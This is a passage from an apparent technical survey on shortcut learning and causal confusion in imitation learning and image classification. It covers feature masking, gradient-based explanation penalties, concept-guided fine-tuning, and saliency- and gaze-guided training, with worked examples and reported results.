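1. Divide the observation into n features. For images, a network called a variational autoencoder compresses each screen into 30 or 50 numbers, and its training encourages each number to capture one source of variation.
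2. Train a single policy to work with any mask. For each example, draw a random list G of n zeros and ones, multiply each feature by its entry in G, and give the policy the result together with G itself. Without G, the policy could not tell a deleted feature from one whose value happens to be zero.
3. Score some of the masks. One way is to let the policy act for a whole episode with a given mask and record the total reward. The other is to collect situations in which the masks disagree most about what to do, ask the expert, and measure how well each mask predicts the answers.
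4. Find a weight wᵢ for each feature so that w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ predicts the scores as closely as possible, up to a constant. Keep the features with positive weights.

With 30 features there are 2³⁰ masks, more than a billion, which is too many to try individually. The weights make the search practical because they are based on the assumption that each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, whatever else the policy receives.

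Suppose the only features are a pedestrian and a brake light. An episode earns 10 points when the policy receives just the pedestrian, 4 when it receives both, and 0 otherwise. The best-fitting weights are 7 for the pedestrian and −3 for the light, so the search keeps the pedestrian and deletes the light.

On two simple control tasks, running the policy with different masks identified the true causes within tens of episodes. On Pong and UpNDown, a driving game, it restored performance to the level imitators reached without the printed number. Asking the expert was ineffective on the Atari games. The method also depends on separating the features cleanly. In one of the control tasks, de Haan and colleagues mixed the features before the search, so that each number combined several features. The reward fell from −137 to −145 when they scored masks by running the policy, and from −140 to −165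 when they asked the expert.

Running the policy has a drawback for a car, because most of the masks tried are bad. It also requires a reward, and people often choose imitation to avoid needing one.

### Finding a mask without a reward

Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, showed that a developer can sometimes choose the mask from demonstrations alone, provided that somebody can set the situation in which each demonstration starts. They start each one in a random state and look at the observation in the first frame. Their method keeps a feature only if some part of the starting state passes two tests:

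- It is statistically related to the feature's value in the first frame.
- It is statistically related to what the expert does over the next few steps.

A pedestrian's position would pass both tests, since moving the pedestrian changes both the image and the expert's driving. The brake light would fail the first test, because its initial value is set before any action takes place and is therefore unrelated to the randomly chosen state. In later frames, earlier events have affected both the light and the state, so almost everything is related to everything else.

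Pfrommer and colleagues prove that, with enough demonstrations, the method will not mask a feature that influences the expert. They assume, among other things, that the expert ignores features unrelated to the true state and reacts in the same way at every time step. The method may still leave some irrelevant features unmasked. For a driver, this seems the safer error to allow, since masking pedestrians would be worse than leaving in a misleading light.

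Pfrommer and colleagues tried the method on a cart that balances a pole and on a two-jointed arm that reaches for a dot. In both, a coloured mark in the corner of the image showed the previous action. With the cart, the automatic mask did nearly as well as covering the mark by hand, but with the arm it did worse. They attribute the shortfall to features that the autoencoder had not separated cleanly, the same weakness that de Haan and colleagues found.

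Chen, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion in Observations* (2025) that clean separation is unnecessary. They trained a simulated two-armed robot to pick up a cube with one arm and pass it to the other while six other cubes lay on the table. A standard policy did much worse once they removed the six cubes, which were irrelevant to the task. They then trained a policy with random masks applied to the image features, searched for the best mask as de Haan and colleagues had, and kept it fixed for the test. They report that this policy did substantially better than the standard one when the extra cubes were removed. It performed about as well as a policy trained on deliberately varied scenes, without additional demonstrations.

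They support this with a proof that the expert's action remains a well-defined function of its causes even when the features influence one another. The proof seems correct, but it doesn't show that a mask can separate the causes from everything else. If every image feature mixes information about the target cube with information about the other six, no mask can remove only the information about the other six. Masks may still work when the mixing is mild, as it may have been in this experiment. Other remedies for causal confusion use recordings of where human experts look.

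### Blanking a robot's main camera

A milder form of masking hides part of the input only some of the time during training and restores all of it afterwards. *MaskVLA* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used it on a two-armed robot with one overhead camera and a camera on each wrist. The robot's vision-language-action model had first learned from a single camera. When developers trained it further on all three, it still relied on the overhead view and largely ignored the wrist cameras, which show more clearly what the grippers are doing. *MaskVLA* therefore replaced the overhead image with a black one in a small random share of training steps, such as 10%.

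The models learned from 50 demonstrations of each of four simulated tasks, all filmed in a tidy white scene. Each task then had 100 test trials in that scene and another 100 with random lighting, textures and clutter. The table compares success rates with and without blanking.

| Task | Tidy scene, without blanking | Tidy scene, with blanking | Varied scene, without blanking | Varied scene, with blanking |
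|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust a bottle | 96% | 98% | 96% | 96% |
| Open a laptop | 70% | 84% | 68% | 80% |
| Put an object in a cabinet | 50% | 76% | 50% | 58% |
| Stack three bowls | 68% | 80% | 6% | 66% |
| Average | 71.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |

The average over both scenes rose from 63.0% to 79.8%. Stacking bowls accounts for 15 of the 20 percentage points gained in the varied scenes, and without that task the average there would rise from about 71% to 78%. The improvement is still fairly consistent across the other results, and blanking an image takes almost no work.

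Jiang and colleagues also present heat maps that show the trained model focusing on the relevant objects. Given the Pong example, such maps are weak evidence about which camera the model uses. Blanking each camera in turn during a test and comparing success rates would be a more direct check.

Because the overhead camera works normally after training, the identical-histories argument gives no guarantee here, and the model may still rely on that camera to any extent. The imitation experiments give some reason for caution. De Haan and colleagues also trained with random masks and then supplied every feature during the test. This helped in only one of the three Atari games, UpNDown, whereas searching for a mask and keeping it in place helped in all three.

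Robots that ignore their instructions need a different mask, which removes whatever else reveals the task. If two equally common tasks are always filmed from different angles, the image leaves no uncertainty about which task the instruction names. Filming both from the same angle, with the same objects in view, raises that uncertainty to one bit at the start of an episode, so a policy that ignores the instruction has to guess.

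Removing features from the scene doesn't remove every cue about the task, because the arm's movement soon shows which task is under way. So a developer should test whether the agent succeeds when given conflicting instructions in separate runs, with the same scene and starting arm position.

### What a mask can leave behind

A mask's shape and position can reveal information about the object it hides. Suppose a developer covers the opponent's paddle in Pong with a black rectangle that moves with it. The rectangle is always at the same height as the paddle, so the agent can follow it just as well. Similarly, OCCAM's binary masks remove an object's colour and texture but keep the position, width and height of its bounding rectangle.

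Movement can also reveal hidden information. In the game Skiing, binary masks remove the direction the skier is facing, but agents performed about as well with masks (−3,264) as with pixels (−3,204). Blüml and colleagues suggest that the agents could work out the direction from successive frames.

There are two simple ways to avoid a telltale outline. One is to fill the gap with the background that would have been there. The other is to cover a fixed area in every frame. When Pfrommer and colleagues removed the coloured mark by hand, they put a white square over the same corner each time. The square's outline never changes, so it provides no information about the previous action, but the square would also hide anything important that passed through that corner.

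Concept bottlenecks can leak information less visibly, because a network trained to produce useful concepts may put more into them than their names describe. Suppose a concept is meant to indicate whether the ball is above the agent's paddle. A true-or-false value can carry at most one bit, but a confidence between 0 and 1, reported to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. The network could report values near 0.9 whenever the ball is above the paddle and use the second decimal place to encode the opponent's height. The concept would look correct to a person reading it, but the action network could still follow the opponent.

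SCoBots reduce this risk because fixed formulas calculate the relations and the object detector is separate from the part that learns to play, so a value labelled as a distance contains only the distance. But deleting a relation may have little effect if the objects remain. When Delfosse and colleagues removed all the relations and left only the properties of each object, agents that used decision trees did worse in six of nine games. Agents that used neural networks did significantly worse in only one, because a network can calculate a missing distance from two positions. Deleting only the distance between the paddles would probably not have kept a neural network from using the opponent, so deleting the whole object was the safer choice.

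One way to look for leaks is to train a separate network to predict the hidden feature from the masked input. If the network succeeds, the information is still there, though the agent may not use it. In Pong, the prediction would succeed even after perfect pruning, because the ball's height alone nearly determines the opponent's. This leak is harmless, since the designers wanted the agent to follow the ball. Testing the agent against the lazy opponent, whose height no longer matches the ball's, distinguishes this leak from one that reveals the opponent's actual position, because only an agent that still receives that position in some form can be misled by it.

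## Penalising a model's explanations during training

A mask removes a feature whether or not it matters in a particular example. A milder approach leaves the input whole and penalises the model for relying on the parts that a person has marked irrelevant. Ross and colleagues introduced this approach in 2017 as right-for-the-right-reasons training. They reasoned that training a model's explanations to match expert knowledge should also bring its behaviour into line with that knowledge, provided that the explanations faithfully describe how the model behaves.

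### The loss, term by term

The explanation here is the input gradient, so the method works with any model whose gradients a computer can calculate. The training loss has three parts:

L = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × small weights

- "Right answers" is the usual label loss. For each training example, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class.
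- "Right reasons" is the sum, over every example n and feature d, of [A(n, d) × g(n, d)]². The annotation matrix A contains a 1 where a person has marked feature d as irrelevant in example n, and a 0 everywhere else. The gradient g(n, d) is how fast the summed log probabilities of all the classes change as feature d changes.
- "Small weights" is the sum of the squares of the model's parameters, a common way to keep a network's output smooth.

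An example with no marked features adds nothing to the middle term, so people can annotate only part of the data. If they mark every feature, the term discourages sensitivity to all of them, which can itself improve performance on new data.

Ross and colleagues considered requiring large gradients on relevant features instead. But when a model is confident, a small change in even a relevant feature may barely affect its output, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient should be.

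They also had reasons to prefer a soft penalty to deleting features. People sometimes mark features wrongly, and under a soft penalty the model can still use a wrongly marked feature if doing so lowers the label loss enough. A feature can also be irrelevant in one example and important in another, so a single list of deletions would not work for both. Finally, testing a model on altered inputs requires someone to decide which alterations are realistic, and calculating a gradient avoids that decision.

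The weight λ₁ sets how much the explanation counts. Developers usually choose such weights by measuring accuracy on validation data held back from training. That can fail here because the validation data usually contain the same shortcut, so a model that uses it scores well. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms of the loss are about equal. In their test, a value ten times too large or too small made little difference, but with a much larger λ₁ the label loss became negligible and the model did no better than guessing.

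### A model with two features

A small logistic model shows what the penalty does. Its inputs are the intended feature x₁ and a shortcut x₂, which both equal +1 in positive training examples and −1 in negative ones. The model computes z = v·x₁ + w·x₂ and gives the positive class the probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Someone has marked x₂ as irrelevant in every example.

The two classes have probabilities p and 1 − p, so the penalty depends on the gradient of log p + log(1 − p) with respect to x₂:

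1. As z increases, log p rises at the rate 1 − p and log(1 − p) falls at the rate p. Their sum changes at the rate 1 − 2p.
2. As x₂ increases, z changes at the rate w.
3. The gradient is therefore (1 − 2p)w, and the penalty is its square.

Suppose v = 0.2 and w = 2. In a positive example, z is 2.2 and p is about 0.9, so the gradient is −1.6 and the penalty is 2.56. If all the weight moves to the intended feature, so that v = 2.2 and w = 0, every training example keeps the same z. The label loss therefore stays the same, while the penalty falls to zero.

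When the shortcut is reversed, as in a positive example with x₂ = −1, the original model gives the correct class a probability of only 0.14, while the new one still gives it 0.9. Neither of the other terms would have produced this result, because the label loss is the same for both models and the small-weights term favours splitting the weight equally, which gives a probability of 0.5 in this example.

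The penalty is zero at p = 0.5 even if w = 2, although the output is most sensitive to the shortcut there. Raising x₂ by 0.1 increases p from 0.50 to 0.55, but at p = 0.9 the same change increases it only to about 0.92. Penalising the gradient of p itself would avoid this problem, but Ross and colleagues found that log probabilities worked best in practice. The problem is harmless in a logistic model because w is the same for every example, so a single confident prediction is enough to penalise it. It may matter in a neural network, where the slope can differ from one example to the next.

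### A zero gradient is not independence

Suppose the shortcut is a word that is either absent (x₂ = 0) or present (x₂ = 1), and a more flexible model ignores x₁ and computes

z = 4.4 × (3x₂² − 2x₂³) − 2.2.

When the word is absent, z is −2.2 and p is 0.1. When it is present, z is 2.2 and p is 0.9. The slope of z is 26.4 × x₂(1 − x₂), which is zero when x₂ is 0 or 1. The penalty is therefore zero at every training example, however large λ₁ is, even though the decision depends entirely on the shortcut.

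A neural network can represent a similar step, flat at the values that occur in training and steep between them. A network that does this satisfies the penalty while still using the shortcut. A developer can detect this by adding or removing the word and comparing the answers.

### The original experiments

Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on three datasets with known alternative rules.

One dataset consisted of handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant and retrained the network, its test accuracy rose from 55% to about 96%, the same as on unaltered digits.

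Another was a set of five-by-five images in four colours. In one class, the four corners always matched and the three middle pixels of the top row all differed. In the other class, neither was true. A network could use either rule to tell the classes apart, and it consistently learned the corner rule. Penalising reliance on the corners made it switch to the top row, but this took about 1,000 annotated images, or 5% of the data. When every small training batch included some annotated images, 50 were enough. Over a wide range of intermediate settings, the network used a mixture of both rules.

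Experiments on the same dataset also showed that annotations can partly replace data. When the researchers penalised every pixel except the corners, the network reached 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 examples, compared with almost 10,000 without the penalty.

For the third dataset, they joined the measurements of 100 irises to those of 100 breast tumours, so that either half of a row could predict its label. The network scored 92%, but only 81% when they removed the four iris measurements from the test data. After they penalised the network for using the iris measurements in training, removing them barely changed its accuracy.

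These tests are good evidence because they altered the shortcut and measured the network's decisions. A network that had merely become flat at the training points would probably have failed them. But the researchers knew every shortcut beforehand and could identify the pixels or columns that contained it, so deleting those would probably have worked too. The results show that a penalty can match a mask in easy cases like these. They don't show whether it does better when the shortcut is harder to isolate.

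The asthma record in the pneumonia data is a hard case because the penalty can discourage the model from using it but can't reverse its effect. Ross and colleagues suggest that later versions could let people specify whether a feature should raise or lower the model's prediction.

### Finding rules that nobody has marked

Sometimes nobody knows which features to mark. For these cases, Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure called find-another-explanation, which trains a series of models that each have to avoid the rules of the earlier ones:

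1. Train a model with no marks.
2. Calculate its input gradients on the whole training set. Mark every component that is at least a certain fraction of the largest, often 0.67. This typically marks 2–5% of the components.
3. Train a new model with a penalty on the marked components.
4. Add the new model's largest gradients to the marks and repeat. Stop when accuracy falls or the explanations no longer change.

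An expert then compares the models and chooses the one with the best explanations. Examples on which the models disagree are especially useful to check.

On the coloured images, the first model used the corners and the second used the top row. The third had no accurate rule left and produced noisy explanations. On the digits, a single repetition restored normal accuracy, though the last models sometimes began to use the grey squares again. The results were less clear on real messages from two online forums, one about atheism and one about Christianity. The words with the largest gradients changed from model to model, but test accuracy was unstable.

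The procedure can also end too early. Ross (2018), in *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, gives the example of points on a plane, with one class at the upper right and the other at the lower left. Either a vertical or a horizontal line would separate them. But the first network learns a diagonal boundary and has large gradients for both coordinates, so the procedure marks both at once and leaves no unmarked feature for the next model to use. Ross proposes training the models at the same time instead.

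### Other explanations and other kinds of feedback

Researchers have since varied almost every part of this method. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting methods as a four-step loop in which the developer selects examples, obtains an explanation of the model's decision on each, asks a person to correct the explanation, and revises the model accordingly.

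The table gives the test accuracy of the six methods they compared on decoy digits and on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square. Their networks were convolutional, which partly explains why the unpenalised one did better on the digits than the one from 2017.

| Explanation used in training | What a person marks | How it changes training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
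| None | Nothing | No change | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Input gradients (the 2017 method) | Irrelevant pixels | Penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Grad-CAM | Irrelevant pixels | Penalty | 97.4% | 78.6% |
| Influence functions | Irrelevant pixels | Penalty | 99.1% | 87.6% |
| Contextual decomposition | Irrelevant pixels | Penalty | 97.1% | 76.7% |
| Grad-CAM | Relevant pixels | Reward | 96.6% | 58.2% |
| LIME | Irrelevant pixels | Adds edited images | 98.9% | 87.7% |

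Grad-CAM produces a coarse heat map from a convolutional network's internal layers. Influence functions use second derivatives. Contextual decomposition separates the contribution of a marked region from that of the rest of the image. LIME hides or alters parts of an input and fits a simple model to the changes in the prediction. The network scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing without any grey squares, so the 2017 method recovered all the lost accuracy on both.

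The methods differ in what they cost:

- **Annotations.** The 2017 method needed only a few dozen annotated images to overcome the shortcut. Adding edited images took considerably more.
- **Computing power.** Influence functions were very expensive to calculate and made training harder to control.
- **Flexibility.** Grad-CAM works only with convolutional networks, whereas adding edited images works with any model.
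- **Late correction.** When Friedrich and colleagues started the correction after 50 rounds of ordinary training, the methods based on influence functions and contextual decomposition failed to recover. The 2017 method did recover, after a sharp temporary drop in accuracy.

They also marked an arbitrary rectangle that covered neither the digit nor the grey square, to check whether the feedback caused the improvement. These useless marks should have had no effect, but with contextual decomposition they raised accuracy on the digits by 17.8 percentage points, almost as much as correct marks did (18.2). Something other than the annotations must have produced most of that gain. With influence functions, the useless marks lowered accuracy by 22.1 points. With the 2017 method, accuracy changed by only 3.3 points.

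Incomplete marks did less harm. Marking only half of each square still gave the 2017 method nearly its full benefit, but was much less effective for edited images because the unmarked half remained in them.

None of the six methods raised accuracy on a real dataset of skin lesions, where a model can use coloured patches beside a lesion as a shortcut, possibly because the images contain other shortcuts too. After training with the 2017 penalty, the model's explanations highlighted dark corners in the images, which Friedrich and colleagues had not known about.

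Rewarding the right features may seem more natural than penalising the wrong ones, particularly in text, where few words are entirely irrelevant. In *Saliency Learning*, Ghaeini, Fern and colleagues (2019) trained a model to detect whether a sentence describes an event, and marked the words that indicate one, such as "attack". Each word enters the network as a list of numbers, so they added up the gradients across that list. The penalty applies only if the total for a marked word is negative, meaning that the word counts against the right answer.

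They applied this to internal layers as well as to the input. Accuracy rose on all four datasets, by 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points. On one event dataset, deleting the marked words reduced the share of events detected by 40.9%, compared with 32.6% for an ordinary model, so the model depended on those words somewhat more. But a marked word needs only a slightly positive gradient to satisfy this loss, and the loss does not penalise the use of other words in the sentence, so the model can still rely on a shortcut there.

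### Penalising the gradient across a region

The step function passed the 2017 penalty because training checked its slope only at 0 and 1. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, instead penalise the largest gradient in a region around each training example, within which only the irrelevant features vary. In the step function, a search that reached halfway from 0 to 1 would find the steepest point.

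A small bound on the gradient over a whole region gives a stronger assurance, because it limits how much the marked features can change the answer within that region. If the slope of an output is at most δ everywhere between two inputs, the output can differ by at most δ times the distance between them.

Finding the exact maximum gradient is impractical for a neural network, so Ghitu and colleagues approximate it in three ways. They try random changes and take the largest gradient, search step by step for a change that produces a large gradient, or calculate an upper bound from the range of values each layer could produce. Only the upper bound guarantees that no larger gradient exists.

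The table gives accuracy on whichever group of test examples a model handles worst.

| Training | Decoy digits | Skin lesions | Plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 22.4% | 51.7% | 52.5% |
| Gradient at the training point (2017) | 85.4% | 63.0% | 64.8% |
| Region, random changes | 88.9% | 78.2% | 66.5% |
| Region, step-by-step search | 89.5% | 66.7% | 79.2% |
| Region, upper bound | 94.7% | 71.5% | 82.3% |

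The upper bound did best on the digits and the plants, but not on the skin lesions. The plant results for the 2017 penalty and for random changes varied by more than 20 percentage points in either direction between training runs.

On the skin lesions, the 2017 penalty improved the worst group's accuracy but lowered the average across groups from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that the penalty made the network insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant pixels. They also argue that the 2017 method relies heavily on the small-weights term, which keeps gradients from changing quickly but makes relevant features harder to learn. The version with random changes raised the average to 87.3%.

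### Concept-guided fine-tuning

Marking pixels by hand is slow, and a mark around a whole object doesn't show which of its parts matter. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, automated the marking for vision transformers, networks that divide an image into patches and exchange information between them. They started with models that had already learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset, and trained them a little further:

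1. A language model lists visible concepts for each category, such as "wings" and "long beak" for a bird.
2. An image model finds these concepts in sample photographs. Concepts that appear in too few of them are dropped, which left 1,852 concepts for 500 categories.
3. In each training image, the areas that contain any of the category's concepts form a mask.
4. A method called AttnLRP traces the classifier's output back through its layers and gives each patch a relevance between 0 and 1.
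5. Training raises the relevance inside the mask and lowers it outside.

The loss for a patch with relevance Φ is −log Φ inside the mask (the concept term) and −log(1 − Φ) outside it (the background term). A background patch has a loss of 2.3 if its relevance is 0.9 and 0.1 if its relevance is 0.1. The background term has more than twice the weight of the concept term. Another term reinforces whichever category the classifier already predicts, right or wrong, to keep the classifier from losing accuracy.

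This took only 1,500 images, three for each of 500 categories. The next table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three vision transformers and one convolutional network.

| Test images | Categories used in fine-tuning | Other categories |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs that standard models get wrong (ImageNet-A) | +7.31 | +7.98 |
| Objects with varied angles and backgrounds (ObjectNet) | +6.06 | +6.49 |
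| Art, cartoons and sculptures (ImageNet-R) | +4.45 | +2.52 |
| Sketches (ImageNet-Sketch) | +2.38 | +0.83 |
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | +0.38 | +0.35 |

On the two hardest sets of photographs, accuracy improved about as much for categories left out of fine-tuning as for those included, so the models had not simply memorised where to look for particular objects. The gains were smaller for sketches and art, which often have plain backgrounds. The models still made many mistakes after fine-tuning. ViT-B, one of the transformers, classified only about a quarter of the ImageNet-A photographs correctly.

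The evidence that concepts work better than whole objects is weaker. On artificially rotated objects, ViT-B's accuracy rose from 40.26% to 52.15% with concept masks, but an earlier method that used hand-drawn outlines of whole objects reached 51.69%. Elisha and colleagues also report ImageNet-A accuracies of 24.11%, 26.05% and 27.76% for the same fine-tuned model in different experiments. That spread is larger than the difference of about 2 points between concept masks and object masks on that dataset.

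Most of the benefit seems to come from suppressing the background, as in the 2017 method. Removing the background term lowered ViT-B's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 24.11% to 19.14%. Removing the term that rewards concepts instead left that accuracy at 24.10%, but lowered accuracy on art and cartoons by about 2 points.

The automatic masks have their own drawbacks. The image model often misses very small parts, such as the beak of a distant bird, and a general-purpose language model may list poor concepts for medical scans or satellite images. The listed concepts can also preserve a shortcut. Elisha and colleagues mention water as useful context for recognising a duck. If "water" is on the list, training encourages the model to rely on water, which may not help it recognise a duck on grass.

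### Penalising a concept inside the network

Some bird classifiers rely on water in the background, a shortcut that developers want to remove. The Waterbirds test uses pictures of land birds and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a version in which the type of bird always matches the background in training, so the labels cannot show whether the classifier should use the bird or the background.

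They penalise the classifier for relying on the concept of a water background, instead of marking pixels. They show it 64 birds, each on a water and a land background, and record its activations, the numbers that one of its layers produces. The average difference in activations between the water and land versions gives a direction, v, that represents the background. The simplest penalty is the square of how fast the classifier's score changes as the activations move along v. This applies the 2017 idea to an internal concept, so it can also cover features that have no fixed place in the image.

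Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 51.6% without a penalty, and between 93% and 97.7% with various forms of the penalty on the last layer.

Some of these forms compare two points instead of measuring a slope. One swaps the amount of background in an image's activations for the amount in another image's, and penalises any change in the score. The same kind of swap would detect the step function, because changing x₂ from 0 to 1 raises z by 4.4 even though the slope is zero at both ends.

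The penalty also has to be updated as the network changes. When Fel and colleagues kept v fixed, accuracy on the worst group still rose, but the earlier layers began to represent the background along a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. In their main experiments, they therefore recalculated v from the same paired images every 100 training steps.

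## Steering an agent's attention with saliency maps and human gaze

An agent's actions partly determine what it observes later, whereas a classifier's answer doesn't affect the next image it receives. If a self-driving car misjudges one frame and drifts out of its lane, the next frame may show a view that never occurred in training. Fang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent-Centric Observation Adaptation for Robust Visual Control under Dynamic Perturbations* that a distorted image can affect later decisions in this way.

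The relevant part of the picture also moves. A grey square stays in its corner, but a ball changes position from frame to frame. A training run can have hundreds of thousands of frames, and few people would mark them all by hand. Researchers have mostly used the agent's own saliency map or recordings of where a human expert looked instead.

### Attention weights, saliency and gaze

Papers in this area use the word "attention" for several quantities that can disagree.

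A saliency map usually shows the agent's input gradient, which can be zero even at a feature that the decision depends on.

A transformer computes an attention weight for each image patch by comparing a query vector q with the patch's key vector k. The weight is proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in each vector, and the weights add up to 1. The network then multiplies each patch's content by its weight and adds the results. A large weight doesn't guarantee a large influence on this sum. If one patch has weight 0.9 and content 0, and another has weight 0.1 and content 10, the sum is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1, all of it from the second patch.

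Gaze is where a person's eyes point, so it doesn't measure the agent. People also notice things at the edge of their vision and sometimes look at things that don't affect what they do.

### Saliency-guided Q-networks

*Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning* (Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues, 2022) introduced SGQN, a method that builds the agent's saliency map into its training. SGQN works with agents that learn a value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward after taking action a when the screen shows image s. Bertoin and colleagues added it to SAC, a standard algorithm for tasks with continuous actions, such as moving a joint.

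1. Calculate how much Q(s, a) changes with each pixel value. SGQN uses guided backpropagation, a version of the input gradient that discards negative values.
2. Keep the pixel values with the highest saliency, usually the top 5%, and set the rest to zero. This gives a mask M.
3. Calculate the value again from the masked image. Add the consistency loss, [Q(s, a) − Q(s × M, a)]², to the usual loss of the value function.
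4. At regular intervals, blend the original image with a random photograph. Train an extra part of the network to predict M from the encoder's output for the blended image. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the image into features, and the value function and the policy share it.

For example, if the value is 80 for the full image and 60 for the masked one, the consistency loss is 20², or 400. The loss shrinks as the value comes to depend mainly on the pixels the mask keeps. The prediction task trains the encoder to preserve information about where those pixels are, even against an unfamiliar background. Bertoin and colleagues describe a virtuous circle in which sharper maps make better training targets, which improve the features, which in turn sharpen the maps.

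The main difference from right-for-the-right-reasons training is that nobody tells the agent which pixels should matter, which limits what the method can correct. An untrained network's saliency map is close to random. Bertoin and colleagues argue that this does little harm, because neighbouring pixels are so similar that a random scatter of them still contains enough information to learn from. But a shortcut that predicts reward throughout training would also appear in the map. If an agent relied on the opponent's paddle in Pong, the mask would probably keep the paddle, and the consistency loss would reinforce the agent's reliance on it. Only the random photographs work directly against irrelevant features, and they mainly disrupt the background.

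The method still involves some human judgement, because the researchers chose the size of the mask by looking at a few examples. They kept only 2% of the pixel values in two tasks with small objects. In one of these, balancing a pole on a cart, keeping 5% rather than 2% lowered the score in the hardest test from 569 to 457.

### Scores against new backgrounds

The researchers used five tasks from the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, in which simulated bodies walk, stand, spin an object, catch a ball in a cup or balance a pole. Agents trained for 500,000 steps against a plain background. The "video easy" test replaces the background with a video, and "video hard" also removes the ground and shadows. The table gives average scores with each part of the method added separately.

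| Training | Plain background | Video easy | Video hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC alone | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| With the consistency loss | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| With the prediction task | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| With both (SGQN) | 938 | 906 | 747 |

The prediction task accounts for all of the improvement against the plain background, but on the hardest test neither part did well without the other. The best earlier method in the comparison, SVEA, which trains the value function on altered images, scored 468 on that test.

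The results on robot tasks were mixed. On a task where a robot arm has to insert a peg into a box, SGQN scored 184 in training, and 111 and 155 in two tests with new colours and textures. In a third such test it scored −72, while another method, SODA, scored 17.

Newer methods have scored higher than SGQN. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Tu and colleagues, 2025) applies the consistency loss to altered images as well as the originals. It also trains the agent to predict what happens next and to choose the same actions whether or not the image has been altered. This method averaged 853 on video hard, compared with 747 for SGQN. On a slightly different set of five tasks, Fang and colleagues report 797 for their own method and 590 for SGQN. Their system repairs each frame and blanks out the background before the agent receives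 it, so it is closer to a mask than to a penalty. The repair network also learned from frames with the benchmark's distortions, which gave the system an advantage.

Sun and colleagues also used the F1 score to measure how well the agents' saliency maps matched the relevant parts of video hard frames. The score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when pixels are missed or wrongly included. SGQN scored 0.463 and SVEA 0.462, although SGQN's average return was 747 and SVEA's was 467. By another measure, which doesn't depend on a single cut-off, SGQN's maps were slightly better (0.862 compared with 0.833). Better-placed saliency therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference in returns.

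### GABRIL and recorded gaze

A human expert's gaze provides information that an agent's own saliency map can't, because it comes from outside the agent. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) used human gaze to counter causal confusion in imitation learning. They recorded people's gaze with an eye tracker during 1,160 minutes of play across 15 Atari games and 71 minutes of driving in CARLA, a driving simulator.

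Each recording becomes a gaze mask with a soft-edged spot wherever the player looked. The mask for a frame also includes fainter, wider spots for gaze in the frames just before and after it. In the Atari games, a look one frame away has a weight of 0.7, and a look two frames away has 0.7² = 0.49. Earlier looks matter because players remember what they have just seen, and later ones matter because players often look at an object shortly before it becomes important. When the eyes rest on something for several frames, the spots add up, while quick jumps between objects barely show up in the mask.

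The training loss is the usual imitation loss plus λ times the squared difference between this mask and the network's activation map. The activation map is computed from the last convolutional layer. The absolute values of the layer's channels are averaged at each position, passed through a softmax so that they are positive and sum to 1, and enlarged to the size of the image. This map measures where the layer is most active, which differs from both saliency and attention weights. Once trained, the agent doesn't need gaze data.

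Their theoretical argument assumes that changing only a confounder leaves the distribution of the expert's gaze unchanged. A confounder here is anything in the scene that is correlated with the right action but shouldn't influence it. If the gaze mask also fully determines the policy's encoding of the image, a confounder can affect the policy's actions only through gaze, so changing the confounder doesn't affect those actions.

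Banayeeanzade and colleagues give several reasons why this can fail:

- Experts are sometimes distracted by irrelevant things, so their gaze does respond to confounders.
- A policy can be robust and useless. One that always takes the same action ignores every confounder.
- A gaze mask leaves out information that the policy needs. A driver may look at a traffic light in the same way whether it is red or green, and a policy that knew only where the driver looked could not tell when to stop. A useful encoding has to contain more than gaze, and the proof no longer covers it.
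- Confusion can also arise over time, when a policy learns to repeat the expert's recent actions. GABRIL isn't designed to prevent this.

### What gaze added

Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested the method on the ordinary games and on versions that displayed the player's previous action on the screen, as de Haan and colleagues had done. For each game they trained eight models and ran each one 100 times. The table gives the average improvement over plain imitation across the 15 games.

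| Method | How it works | Ordinary games | Previous action displayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRIL | Predicts gaze as well as actions | 5.2% | 12.8% |
| GMD | Uses gaze to decide which parts of the network's activity to drop | 9.6% | 17.9% |
| OREO | Hides random objects, without gaze | 13.0% | 11.3% |
| GABRIL | Matches activity to gaze | 13.0% | 27.1% |
| GABRIL with GMD | Combines the two | 22.7% | 32.7% |

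The 179% figure in the paper's abstract compares GABRIL's improvement with the improvements of other methods, rather than comparing their scores. In CARLA, GABRIL improved the driving score by 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on unfamiliar ones.

Gaze was most useful where there was a known confounder. In the ordinary games, hiding random objects worked equally well and needed no eye tracker. GABRIL didn't make its agents ignore the displayed action completely. An agent that did should score about the same whether or not the action is displayed, but GABRIL's scores were lower with it displayed in 14 of the 15 games. In Demon Attack, a shooting game, the score fell from 1,123 to 437. In the median game, displaying the action lowered plain imitation's score by about 26% and GABRIL's by about 18%.

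### Gaze without an eye tracker

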